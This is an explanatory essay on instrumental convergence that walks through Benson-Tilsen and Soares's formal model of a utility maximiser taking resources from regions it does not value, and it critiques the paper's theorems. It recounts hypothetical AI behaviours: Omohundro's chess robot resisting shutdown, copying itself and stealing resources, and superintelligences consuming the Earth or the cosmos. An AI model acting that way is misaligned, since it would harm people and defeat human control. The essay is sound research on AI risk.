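# Why a utility maximiser takes resources from parts of the world it does not value: the formal result and its limits

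## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The usual example is acquiring resources. The thesis matters most in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where writers use it to explain how a powerful system with a harmless-sounding goal might still do great damage. It rested on informal argument for years, until Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a small mathematical model and proved a version of it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

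Their version divides the universe into "regions" and concerns an agent that values what happens in only some of them. The agent still has a reason to take matter, energy and machines from the other regions, because it can move them to a region it values and use them there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that supported the work, summarised the result in *New paper*, an announcement on its website. It said that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions to which they are indifferent, provided that the resources are worth more than what the agents give up to extract them. That condition is easy to leave out in conversation, but the claim depends on it.

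### Goals, utility and sums

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of aeroplane passengers, who all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. In the same way, an agent can gather resources on a vast scale even if none of its final goals is to have resources.

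A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A person deciding on dinner might give curry a 10, pasta a 7 and going hungry a 0. When theorists write that an agent "cares about" or "wants" something, they usually mean only that its utility function gives higher numbers to some outcomes than to others, and they are not making a claim about feelings.

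A utility maximiser takes the available option with the highest utility. When outcomes are uncertain, it compares probability-weighted averages, which economists call expected utility. Suppose a traveller wants to reach San Francisco and can buy a ticket for $20,000 from one seller or $400 from another. The $20,000 ticket would help, compared with staying at home, but a maximiser with other uses for the money will not buy it. Arbital uses this example to illustrate why showing that an action would help with most goals is not enough to show that agents with those goals would take it. Any such argument must also show that no other option would serve those goals better.

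The last of the preliminary ideas is additive utility, which is utility that comes as a sum of one term for each region, each term depending on that region's state and nothing else. With n regions in states s₁ to sₙ:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

A gardener scores the front bed at 6, the vegetable bed at 3 and a strip of ground behind the shed at 4, for a total of 13. The strip scores 4 in every state, whether it is deep topsoil or bare clay, so the gardener is indifferent to it in the model's sense. If ten barrowloads of its topsoil would raise the front bed from 6 to 8, the total would rise to 15, so the gardener would move the soil and leave the strip as clay, despite having nothing against it. But if the hauling also used up the only afternoon free for the vegetables, and that bed fell from 3 to 0, the total would be 12 and the soil would stay where it was.

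Many ordinary preferences are not additive. A gardener who wants two beds to match cannot score them separately, because the value of red tulips in one depends on what grows in the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares adopt the additive form because it defines exactly what it means for an agent to value one place for its own sake and another only for what it supplies.

### From "drives" to a thesis

The general idea became well known largely through the work of the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he started from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics and named four drives that he expected in any system able to improve itself: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper people usually cite, he explained that by a "drive" he meant a tendency that will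 be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the argument in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He begins with any system that chooses actions according to how likely they are to achieve its goal. Improving its own software or hardware is especially useful to such a system, because it will do everything better afterwards. While looking for improvements, it will find ways in which it wastes resources. Omohundro's example is a circular preference. Somebody who would rather be in Memphis than in New York, in New York than in Chicago, and in Chicago than in Memphis will drive round and round, using up time and energy without ever being better off. He then appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, which he takes to show that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or else others can exploit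 it. He concludes that self-improving systems should come to resemble maximisers, and that a maximiser will acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of these helps it achieve almost any goal.

Omohundro deliberately chose a harmless-sounding example, a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, lists ways such systems might get what others hold, ranging from trade to murder.

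The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence, and a more careful wording. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if agents with a "wide range" of final goals, in many different situations, would be more likely to succeed once they had reached it. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. He paired this thesis with another, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims, so it is important to know what machines with very different aims would have in common.

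Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people regularly file tax returns, yet nobody speaks of a drive to file them. He was also less convinced than Omohundro of the pressure towards perfect rationality. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never expects to meet one, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves itself some effort. This weakens Omohundro's argument that a system capable of self-improvement will become a maximiser of expected utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a maximiser from the start, so their theorems do not show whether real systems will become one.

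The closest precursor to the formal result is Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos even if it intrinsically valued only one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could use the surplus to build computers that work out better uses for the resources at home, or to build ever stronger defences around the place it values. Each further gain might be much smaller than the last, but so would the effort needed to get it, since one successful self-reproducing probe could go on to colonise a large part of the observable universe after a single launch. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or for one with rivals as powerful as itself. Arbital gives the example of an agent with a still smaller goal, to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. With more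 energy and another fortress, that agent could always raise its probability of success a little, say from 0.999 to 0.9999.

An older thought experiment, attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagines an AI tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof faster. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the story from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, while Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine uses up the whole solar system, credits Minsky only as a possible source. The case is extreme because the AI's goal places no value on the state of the oceans, the forests or almost any other region of the Earth, so on this argument all of those regions are available as material.

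### Why anyone wanted a theorem

These arguments rest on plausibility, and people disagreed widely about what was plausible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the earlier case as purely philosophical and report that some readers found Omohundro's claim obvious while others found it preposterous. Among the doubters they name Mark Waser, who held that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Doubts continued after 2016. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, dismisses as misguided a news article that took the danger seriously.

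The claim left room for such disagreement because it didn't specify how wide a "wide range" of goals had to be. An Arbital entry offers one definition, which takes all the short computer programs that could serve as workable utility functions and calls a type of strategy convergent if the best plans for at least 90 per cent of them fall within it. But nobody has run that count, and the entry leaves the percentage to intuitive judgement, which people can still dispute.

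Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked about one agent at a time rather than "most goals". They asked whether an agent's best plan, given its utility function and the actions open to it, will take resources from a region it does not value. According to MIRI, the aim was to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more precise and to test them in simple settings. A sceptic who thinks a powerful agent would have no reason to bother with part of the world must now either reject one of the model's assumptions or show that, in the case at hand, taking the resources uses up more than it yields.

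MIRI says Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, wrote the paper with contributions from Soares, then the institute's executive director. They presented it as a poster at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They credit the model's core idea to Benya Fallenstein, who had written other papers with Soares, in their acknowledgements.

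Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems are "not mathematically difficult" and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. That is a fair description, and because the proofs are so easy, almost everything of interest lies in the set-up: what counts as a region, what counts as a resource, what the agent can do and what it knows. They are more ambitious about what the result shows, announcing that under very general assumptions intelligent rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". Elsewhere in the paper they add that the model supports Omohundro and Bostrom only so far as such simple models apply to reality. The two statements are compatible, but the first on its own suggests more than the theorems prove.

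### Can anyone predict a superintelligence?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that some facts about a superintelligence's behaviour can be predicted even if its individual actions cannot. They are answering an objection, which they attribute to F. A. B. Cortese and "many others", that a machine able to outperform the best human minds in practically every field would be inherently unpredictable, so nothing useful could be proved about what it will do. Their answer uses chess. A person playing against a program with enormous computing power cannot predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does. But the person can be very confident that the program will win, and should be more confident the stronger it is, even though its moves become harder to predict. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent's plan will belong to the very large class of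 plans in which it acquires matter and energy, without predicting how it will acquire them.

The reply answers the sweeping form of the objection, but it does not carry over completely. We can predict the winner at chess because we know the program's goal. When an agent's final goal is unknown, the forecast is about an intermediate step, which is more like predicting that a strong player will keep its pawns. It usually will, but Arbital uses this same example as a warning. A good chess program has no rule about protecting pawns, and it gives one up when that is the surest route to checkmate.

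## How does the model describe the agent and its universe?

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the universe is divided into regions, time passes in steps, and nothing happens by chance. There are finitely many possible states and actions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. When it stops, the state of the universe gets a score. Thorstad (2024) calls this set-up the Regional Allocation Model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a philosopher's critique of this and similar results.

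A universe with two regions illustrates the model. Region g is a building site, worth 10 to the agent if a building stands there at the end and 0 if the site is bare. Putting up the building takes one unit of fuel, and the agent starts with none. Region h contains a fuel deposit that yields one unit when the agent mines it. The agent is indifferent to h, so a full deposit and an empty one are worth the same to it.

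### Regions, states and actions

The model numbers its regions from 1 to n. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ from Sᵢ, the set of its possible states. The building site can be bare or built, and the deposit can be full or empty. The state of the whole universe is a list of the regions' states, so the example starts at (bare, full).

Each region also has a set of actions, Aᵢ, and at every step the agent picks one action for each region. A transition function Tᵢ then gives the region's next state. It takes two inputs, the action and the current state:

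Tᵢ: Aᵢ × Sᵢ → Sᵢ

BUILD turns a bare building site into a built one, and MINE turns the full deposit in h into an empty one. Tᵢ does not take any other region's state or action as input, so mining h does not directly change g. A region's past affects its next state only through its present state, so Thorstad describes the rule as a Markov process, the standard term for a process whose next state depends on the present one and not on how it got there.

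Every region's list of actions includes one called HALT, which the agent can take even with no resources, so it always has a legal move. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify what HALT does to a region, so a modeller can let the region change while the agent does nothing, as a forest grows when nobody touches it. In the example, HALT leaves the region unchanged.

### Resources

R is the set of all the resources the agent could ever have, and R(t) is its pool, the part of R that it holds at step t. In the example, R contains a single unit of fuel, and the pool at step 0 is empty. Because R is a set and not a quantity, two units of fuel would be two separate items in R, and the agent would either have or lack each one.

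At each step the agent can allocate resources from its pool to the regions. It cannot allocate the same item to two regions in the same step, and it does not have to allocate everything.

For every possible bundle of resources a region can receive, the model specifies which of the actions in Aᵢ the agent can take there. With no fuel, the only action available on the building site is HALT, and with one unit the agent can choose between HALT and BUILD. Availability depends only on the bundle, not on the region's state, so MINE remains available for h after the deposit is empty, although it no longer yields anything.

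A second rule, the resource transition function, keeps track of what comes back. It takes the resources allocated to a region, the action there and the region's state, and it gives the set of resources the agent gets from that region. BUILD takes in a unit of fuel and returns nothing, so the fuel is gone. MINE takes in nothing and, if the deposit is full, returns a unit of fuel. HALT, in the example, returns whatever the agent put in. The pool at the next step is then:

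R(t+1) = (R(t) minus everything allocated) ∪ (everything the regions return)

The symbol ∪ means that the two sets are combined. The first bracket contains the resources that the agent did not allocate, which carry over to the next step unchanged. Fuel in the pool, for example, does not leak or decay, and storing it uses no resources.

The whole example fits in a small table.

| | Region g, the building site | Region h, the fuel deposit |
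|---|---|---|
| States | bare, built | full, empty |
| Actions | BUILD, HALT | MINE, HALT |
| Resources needed | one unit of fuel for BUILD | none |
| Resources returned | none after BUILD | one unit of fuel after MINE if the deposit is full, otherwise none |
| Utility | 10 if built, 0 if bare | 0 in either state |

### Feasible strategies

A strategy specifies an action and an allocation for every region at every step, from step 0 to a last step k, when the agent must choose HALT in every region. Because nothing in this universe is random, a strategy determines the whole history, and the agent loses nothing by choosing its strategy before step 0.

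A strategy is feasible if the history it describes obeys the rules. The states must follow the transition functions, and the pool must follow the formula above. The agent can allocate only what is in its pool at the time, and it can take an action in a region only if the resources allocated to that region make the action available. For this last condition, the paper's formal list refers to the whole pool, while the text before it refers to the region's own share. This looks like a misprint. Benson-Tilsen and Soares must mean the share, because otherwise a single unit of fuel would let the agent build in every region at once.

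In the example, the best feasible strategy is to mine first and build second.

| Step | State of g | State of h | Pool | Allocation | Action in g | Action in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bare | full | empty | none | HALT | MINE |
| 1 | bare | empty | one unit of fuel | the fuel goes to g | BUILD | HALT |
| 2 | built | empty | empty | none | HALT | HALT |

With two steps of action before the final HALT, only six sequences of actions are feasible. The agent cannot build at step 0 because it has no fuel. If it leaves deposit h alone at step 0, it can mine or halt at step 1, but it is too late to build, so both sequences score 0. If it mines h at step 0, it can build or not at step 1, and in either case it can mine h again or leave it alone. Two of these four sequences end with a building and score 10, and they differ only in whether the agent mines the empty deposit at step 1.

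The proofs also need two variations on feasibility. The first applies to a partial strategy, which covers only some of the regions. Such a strategy is feasible if it would obey the rules in a universe containing only those regions. The second variation adds resources to the pool from outside at stated steps. If the building site were the entire universe, the agent could only HALT, and its best score would be 0. With one unit of fuel delivered from outside, it could build, and its best score would be 10. The difference measures how much the fuel is worth to the agent, whatever its source. The paper's theorems on when an agent must take resources from a region depend on such comparisons.

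### The score and the agent

The agent has additive utility, so the score of the universe is the sum of the terms Uᵢ(sᵢ), one for each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this sum to the final state only. In the example, the final state is (built, empty), which scores 10 + 0 = 10. The score doesn't depend on how early the agent finishes or what happens to a region along the way. The agent could tear down a building it values, use the parts elsewhere and rebuild before the end, and that region would score the same as if the agent had never touched the building.

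Thorstad's restatement instead adds up the utility of the states at every step. If the plan runs to step 5, an agent that mines at step 0 and builds at step 1 has a building from step 2 to step 5, for a total utility of 40 in Thorstad's version. An agent that starts one step later gets 30. In the original version, both get 10. Thorstad's version gives the agent a reason to hurry, and it makes temporary damage to a valued region count against a plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the original version in their proofs.

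With the score in place, they can define the agent in a single line, as whatever picks a feasible strategy with the highest utility:

agent = argmax U(strategy), over all feasible strategies

"Argmax" means the option, or options, for which the quantity is largest. A best strategy always exists because doing nothing is always feasible and the universe has only finitely many possible final states. The definition leaves out how the agent finds the strategy, and it doesn't model learning, mistakes or limited time to think. MIRI counted this as an advantage, because a model that assumes little about how an AI system works inside can apply before anyone knows how advanced systems will be built. However, the model makes the large assumption that the agent knows every rule of its universe and never miscalculates.

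Several strategies can tie for best, as two did in the example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not say which of them the agent will choose, and instead study the whole set of optimal strategies. This affects how to read their theorems, because "some optimal strategy takes resources from h" is a much weaker statement than "every optimal strategy does". In the example the stronger statement is true, since the agent cannot get 10 without mining.

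### Technology and space travel

Resources in the model can include more than matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also count technology, by which they mean machines and techniques for turning some resources into others. They represent a technology as an item in R and add an action available only to an agent that has that item.

Suppose that h yields crude oil instead of fuel, and that the building still needs fuel. R now contains crude oil, fuel and a refinery. When the agent allocates both the oil and the refinery to a region, it can take a new action there, REFINE, which consumes the oil and returns fuel and the refinery, which the agent can use again. An agent that starts with a refinery now needs three steps before its final HALT: mine, refine and build. If it starts without one, and a third region can supply one, the agent has an instrumental reason to get the refinery even though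 its utility function gives no value to refineries.

The rule that no item can go to two regions at once suits physical resources, such as a refinery, better than knowledge, because engineers in two cities can use the same blueprint on the same day. To represent this, a modeller has to list several copies of the blueprint as separate items and let one action produce them all.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modelling space travel similarly, by giving the agent only actions that have no effect in a distant region until it has obtained and used the resources needed to get there. If h is on another planet, it can start in a state called "unreached", in which MINE yields nothing. An agent with a rocket allocates it to h and takes the action LAND, which uses up the rocket and changes the state of h to "full". The agent can then mine as before. They call space travel a convergent instrumental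 goal because each new region offers the agent either something to improve by its own standards or something to use elsewhere. In this example, the rocket is useful only because it gives the agent access to resources it can use elsewhere.

### The pool as the only link between regions

Regions affect each other only through resources, as when the agent takes fuel out of h and uses it in g. Nothing that happens in h can change the state of g directly, and the value of g does not depend on the state of h. If the model had no resources, the agent could find the best plan for each of the n regions separately, and its choices in a region it was indifferent to would not affect its score.

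Separate regions also allow the agent to be indifferent to one place while it values another. If the building site and the deposit were a single region with four possible states, the agent would not be indifferent to it, because its utility would depend on whether the building was there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries.

Computer scientists had already worked on problems of this kind. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choices in which the next state depends on the current state and the action. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues studied problems made up of many tasks with independent utilities, where work on one task does not affect the status of any other. They used this structure to save computation by not listing every joint state, of which there are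 more than a million for twenty tasks with two states each.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model. Its subproblems are linked only by limits on the resources the agent can use at each step, and it includes an idle action that, much like HALT, uses none. But no action can raise those limits. The agent therefore has no reason to do anything but idle in a subproblem that gives no reward, since acting there could only use up resources that might be useful elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions can add to the pool of resources, which can give the agent a reason to act in a region it does not value.

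### Why more resources never hurt

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are "never detrimental" to the agent. In the model, this follows from the rule that unallocated resources carry over. Suppose two agents have the same utility function and the same universe, but the second starts with everything the first has and more. The second agent can copy every action and allocation in the first one's best strategy and leave the extra resources in its pool. At every later step, its pool will still contain everything the first agent has. The regions respond to actions and allocations, not to unallocated resources, so they go through the same states in both cases and end with the same score. The second agent can therefore do at least as well as the first, and it may have a better plan that uses the extra resources.

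The agent's freedom to leave resources unallocated matters to this argument because the model does not require that allocating more resources to a region always makes more actions available there. A modeller could specify that the agent can BUILD with one unit of fuel but not with two, perhaps because the site is too small to store the second unit safely. The agent would still lose nothing by having two units, because it could allocate one and keep the other in the pool.

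*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general argument that adding feasible policies cannot lower the best expected value an agent can attain, provided that the old options keep their value and remain available on the same terms. The best value may also stay the same. If the agent in the example began with two units of fuel, it would still score 10, because it has only one building to put up. It would not need to mine h, although mining would do it no harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say informally that an agent will take any action that increases its pool unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Their claim is stronger than this argument supports, because an agent with all the fuel it can use can leave the rest in the ground without lowering its score.

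The argument also compares two pools only when one contains the other. It cannot show whether an agent is better off with a unit of fuel or with a refinery, since neither pool contains the other and the answer depends on what else is in the universe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, runs into a similar problem in a more abstract framework. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it might be of limited use for prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

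Having resources is also different from getting them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that acquiring a resource can take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others. The regional model can represent many of these effects in the actions and regions, but not in the pool. To get fuel from h, the agent must empty the deposit. If it valued a full deposit at 12 instead of being indifferent, it would lose 12 by mining and gain only a building worth 10, so it would leave the fuel where it was. A unit of fuel already in its pool would still do it no harm.

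## When must the agent take resources from a region it does not value?

The fuel example has only six feasible sequences of actions, so we can list them all and see that the best ones mine region h. A universe of any realistic size has far too many strategies for that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore look for conditions that someone could check without searching through every strategy, and they prove three theorems. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent does not value. Under the stricter conditions of Theorem 2, every optimal strategy does. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that values the region, but not too much.

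### Null actions, cheap lunches and free lunches

If an agent is indifferent to region i, meaning that Uᵢ is constant, its actions there can affect its utility only through the resources they return. The definitions therefore classify actions by those resources.

Suppose the agent allocates the set of resources Rᵢ to region i and gets back the set Rᵢ′. The action is null if Rᵢ′ ⊆ Rᵢ, meaning that the agent gets back nothing it didn't put in, and non-null otherwise. The action preserves resources if Rᵢ′ ⊇ Rᵢ, meaning that the agent gets back at least everything it put in. An action can meet either condition, both or neither, as the fuel example and its refinery variant show.

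| Action | Goes in | Comes back | Null? | Preserves resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE, deposit full | nothing | fuel | no | yes |
| MINE, deposit empty | nothing | nothing | yes | yes |
| HALT | fuel | fuel | yes | yes |
| BUILD | fuel | nothing | yes | no |
| REFINE | crude oil, refinery | fuel, refinery | no | no |

A null action can still change a region a great deal. BUILD is null, and so is an action that flattens a forest and returns no timber. A non-null action does not always leave the agent better supplied. REFINE is non-null because the fuel it returns is new, even though it uses up the oil. An action that used up a hundred items and returned a single different one would also be non-null.

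A cheap lunch in region i is a partial strategy for that region alone in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. It may need resources from elsewhere, but each action gives back whatever it uses. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources from elsewhere. In the fuel example, mining h once and then halting is a free lunch. If the deposit lay under rock and the agent needed a drill from elsewhere, which came back undamaged along with the fuel, mining would be a cheap lunch but not a free one.

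The last definition concerns whether borrowing resources for region i interferes with what the agent does in other regions. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if, at every step, it uses only resources that the strategy either allocates to region i or leaves unallocated. Suppose the agent's strategy uses the drill on the building site at step 0 and leaves it idle at step 1. A cheap lunch that needs the drill at step 1 is compatible with this strategy, but one that needs it at step 0 is not. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy because it borrows nothing.

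### When some optimal strategy takes resources

The theorems build on a lemma about swapping one activity in region i for another.

Lemma 1. Let b be a feasible strategy in which every action in region i is null, and suppose that i has a cheap lunch compatible with b. Let c be the strategy that follows the cheap lunch in i and matches b everywhere else. Then c is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to i, c has the same score as b.

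The main thing to prove is that c is feasible, because under c the agent might run short of something that b uses in another region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule this out by showing, one step at a time, that the agent's pool under c always contains everything in its pool under b.

The two pools are the same at step 0. Suppose that at some step the pool under c contains the pool under b. Under c, the agent can then make all of b's allocations outside region i, and compatibility ensures that it also has the resources the cheap lunch requires. The other regions return the same resources in both cases, because their states and the agent's actions there are the same, so only region i can make a difference. Under b, the action in i is null, so the agent ends the step with nothing beyond what it would have had by keeping those resources in its pool. Under c, the action preserves resources, so the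 agent ends the step with everything it would have had by keeping them. The pool under c therefore contains the pool under b at the next step too and, by induction, at every step.

Since c is feasible and matches b in every other region, those regions finish in the same states under both and contribute the same amount to the score. Region i may finish in a different state, but an agent indifferent to region i gives all of that region's states the same utility. So b and c have equal scores, which completes the proof.

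By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region i, and i has a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in i.

If the optimal strategy already has a non-null action in i, the result holds. If all its actions there are null, by Lemma 1 the agent can swap in the cheap lunch. The new strategy includes a non-null action in i and has the same score, so it is also optimal.

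Free lunches are compatible with every strategy. As a corollary, if region i has a free lunch, then any agent indifferent to i has an optimal strategy with a non-null action there.

These results show only that some optimal strategy takes the resources, so other optimal strategies may not. For example, an agent that starts with all the fuel it can use scores 10 whether or not it mines the deposit. Mining is optimal, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but so is leaving h untouched. Thorstad summarises the theorem as showing only that agents "don't mind" cheap lunches.

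A tiny preference about the state of h can also break the tie. If the agent valued a full deposit at 0.01 more than an empty one, leaving h alone would score 10.01 and mining it would score 10, so every optimal strategy would leave the deposit alone. If the agent instead valued an empty deposit at 0.01 more, every optimal strategy would mine it. Theorem 1 describes an agent that is completely indifferent to the state of h.

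Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that their result makes non-null actions hard to rule out. They write that ruling them out would require at least verifying that no partial strategy in region h is a cheap lunch for any optimal strategy. This is correct, but being unable to rule out an action is a weak reason to expect it. Anyone worried about h wants to know when the agent has no equally good alternative.

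### When every optimal strategy takes resources

Under Theorem 2, whether the agent must take resources from region i, which it does not value, depends on how two scores compare. The first, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call u, is the highest score the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from i. The second is the score of a plan for those same regions that does use resources from i.

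Theorem 2. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i. Suppose also that i has a cheap lunch, and that there is a plan b for the other regions, feasible with extra resources from outside them, such that:

1. the cheap lunch is compatible with b;
2. the region's net output (what comes back, less what went in) covers what b draws from outside;
3. b scores more than u.

Then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i.

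Condition 2 in the paper is a formula for each step, and its time indices do not quite match the earlier definition of extra resources. It is evidently meant to require that the resources from i be in the pool by the time b needs them.

In the proof, the agent follows the cheap lunch in i and plan b everywhere else. This combination is feasible because the cheap lunch uses nothing that b needs, and region i supplies whatever b would otherwise lack. Its utility is U(b) + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the fixed utility the indifferent agent assigns to every state of i.

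Now take any strategy e whose actions in i are all null. Whatever the agent puts into i under e, it gets back no more than that. It could have kept those resources in its pool and still done everything that e does in the other regions. So the part of e outside i is feasible without any help from i, and it can score at most u. Putting the two together:

U(cheap lunch with b) = U(b) + uᵢ > u + uᵢ ≥ U(e)

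Strategy e is therefore not optimal. Since e could be any strategy with only null actions in i, every optimal strategy has at least one non-null action in i.

In the original fuel example, the agent starts with nothing and cannot build without fuel from h, so u is 0. Plan b is to wait for a unit of fuel and then build, which scores 10. Condition 1 holds because mining h is a free lunch, and condition 2 holds because mining h yields the one unit that b needs. Condition 3 holds because 10 is more than 0. Every optimal strategy therefore mines h, which agrees with the list of six sequences. If the agent starts with its own unit of fuel, u is already 10 and no plan can beat it, so condition 3 fails.

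The combined plan in the proof is a benchmark that no strategy with only null actions in i can reach. It need not be the agent's best plan, because the agent may do better still by taking resources from i in a different way. Arbital uses a similar benchmark for a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine, initially unopposed, could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and absorbing all the matter it could reach, we should expect it to make at least that many, whatever it does. To predict that it will stay at home, we would need a reason to think that doing so yields even more paperclips.

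Condition 3 can also fail when the agent can get the same resources elsewhere. Suppose a third region, j, has a fuel deposit just like the one in h, and the agent is indifferent to both regions. The best score without h is now 10, because the agent can mine j, and the best score without j is also 10, because it can mine h. Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to either region by itself. Every optimal strategy mines at least one of the two deposits, but some leave h alone and others leave j alone. According to Arbital, an agent is unlikely to do better without a strategy as broad as "acquire resources", but there may well be a superior alternative to a narrow one, such as mining with pickaxes. Mining h is also a narrow strategy.

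If there were a second building site, also worth 10, the agent could score 10 using only the fuel from j, and 20 using the fuel from h as well. Theorem 2 would then apply to h, and to j by the same argument. In this example, the agent can leave h alone without lowering its score only as long as the deposit in j supplies all the fuel it can use.

The corollary about free lunches holds for every agent indifferent to region i, whatever else it wants, but it shows only that the agent may take resources from i. Theorem 2 shows that the agent must take them when the theorem's conditions hold, and condition 3 depends on the agent's utility function. For example, the corollary applies to an agent that is indifferent to every region wherever there is a free lunch, but that agent never satisfies condition 3 because all its strategies score the same. Neither result gives the proportion of goals for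 which agents must take the resources, so neither establishes the "nearly always" in MIRI's summary.

### When the agent cares about the region

Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. It uses the range of the agent's utility in region i, which is the difference between the best and the worst states the region could be in:

Δuᵢ = max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ

Theorem 3. Suppose the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, except that the agent need not be indifferent to region i, and suppose that b scores more than u + Δuᵢ. Then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i.

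The proof is the earlier one with the worst case built in. Suppose the cheap lunch leaves region i in the state the agent likes least, while a strategy e with only null actions there leaves it in the state the agent likes most. Even then:

U(cheap lunch with b) ≥ U(b) + min Uᵢ > u + Δuᵢ + min Uᵢ = u + max Uᵢ ≥ U(e)

So e is still not optimal. For an indifferent agent the range is 0, which makes Theorem 2 a special case of Theorem 3.

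Suppose the agent in the fuel example values a full deposit at 3 and an empty one at 0. The range for h is 3 and the gain from a building is 10, so the theorem applies and every optimal strategy mines h. Leaving the deposit alone scores 3, while mining it and building scores 10. The agent would leave the deposit full if it had no use for the fuel, but it values the building more.

With a range of 12, the theorem does not apply, because a gain of 10 is too small. The agent may still mine region h, depending on how it values the outcomes there. If, as before, a full deposit is worth 12 and an empty one 0, it leaves the deposit alone. If those values are reversed, mining and building scores 22, so the agent mines. It also mines if a full deposit is worth 12, an empty one 11 and a flooded one 0. The range is still 12, but mining loses only 1 in region h, so mining and building scores 21, against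 12 for leaving the deposit alone. The theorem compares the gain with the most the agent could lose in the region, even if the plan in question would never cause that loss.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret Theorem 3 as a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. If some actions in the real world produce more resources than they consume, and those resources give agents the freedom to do other things, they think it fair to call such actions convergent instrumental goals. They add that an agent will refrain from such an action only if its utility function over the region strongly discourages it. Here they again overlook agents that already have enough fuel or can get it from j. Extra freedom to act also does not satisfy the theorem unless the extra options raise the best score the agent can reach.

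### The argument in one line

The core of Theorems 2 and 3 fits into a sentence that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not themselves write. It is a restatement, in which "draws on region i" means "has a non-null action there":

If some plan that draws on region i beats every plan that does not, then all the best plans draw on region i.

This is true by the definition of "best". It has the same structure as Arbital's point about the plane tickets, that an action must do better than every alternative, not just help.

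The one-line version is almost a tautology, so the hard part is finding out whether its first half is true. The theorems divide that task into smaller ones. To apply Theorem 2, one needs an upper limit on what the agent can achieve without region i, which can be found without knowing what the region contains. One also needs a cheap lunch in i and a plan elsewhere that together exceed the limit. There is no need to find the agent's best strategy or work out everything it might do in i.

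Because of this shortcut, the theorems apply only where there is a cheap lunch, a term defined more narrowly than it first appears.

### The trouble with solar panels

Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce cheap lunches as a model of actions that "pay for themselves", but their example, solar panels, does not fit the paper's own definition. Every action in a cheap lunch must return everything that went into it. Making the panels takes a lot of energy, and only a later action, collecting sunlight with them, recovers it.

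A small example shows the problem. Region h is now a desert that the agent is indifferent to, and the agent starts with one unit of energy. It can INSTALL panels in h, which uses up one unit and returns nothing. It can then COLLECT, which needs no resources and returns two new units. On the building site, one unit of energy is enough to build a hut worth 4, and two are enough to build a house worth 10.

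Without resources from the desert, the agent's best score is 4. With three steps before the final HALT, it can install panels, collect from them and build the house, for a score of 10. Every optimal strategy therefore takes resources from h. Yet none of the three theorems applies, because h has no cheap lunch. The only non-null action there is collecting from installed panels, and to have panels the agent must first take an action that does not preserve resources.

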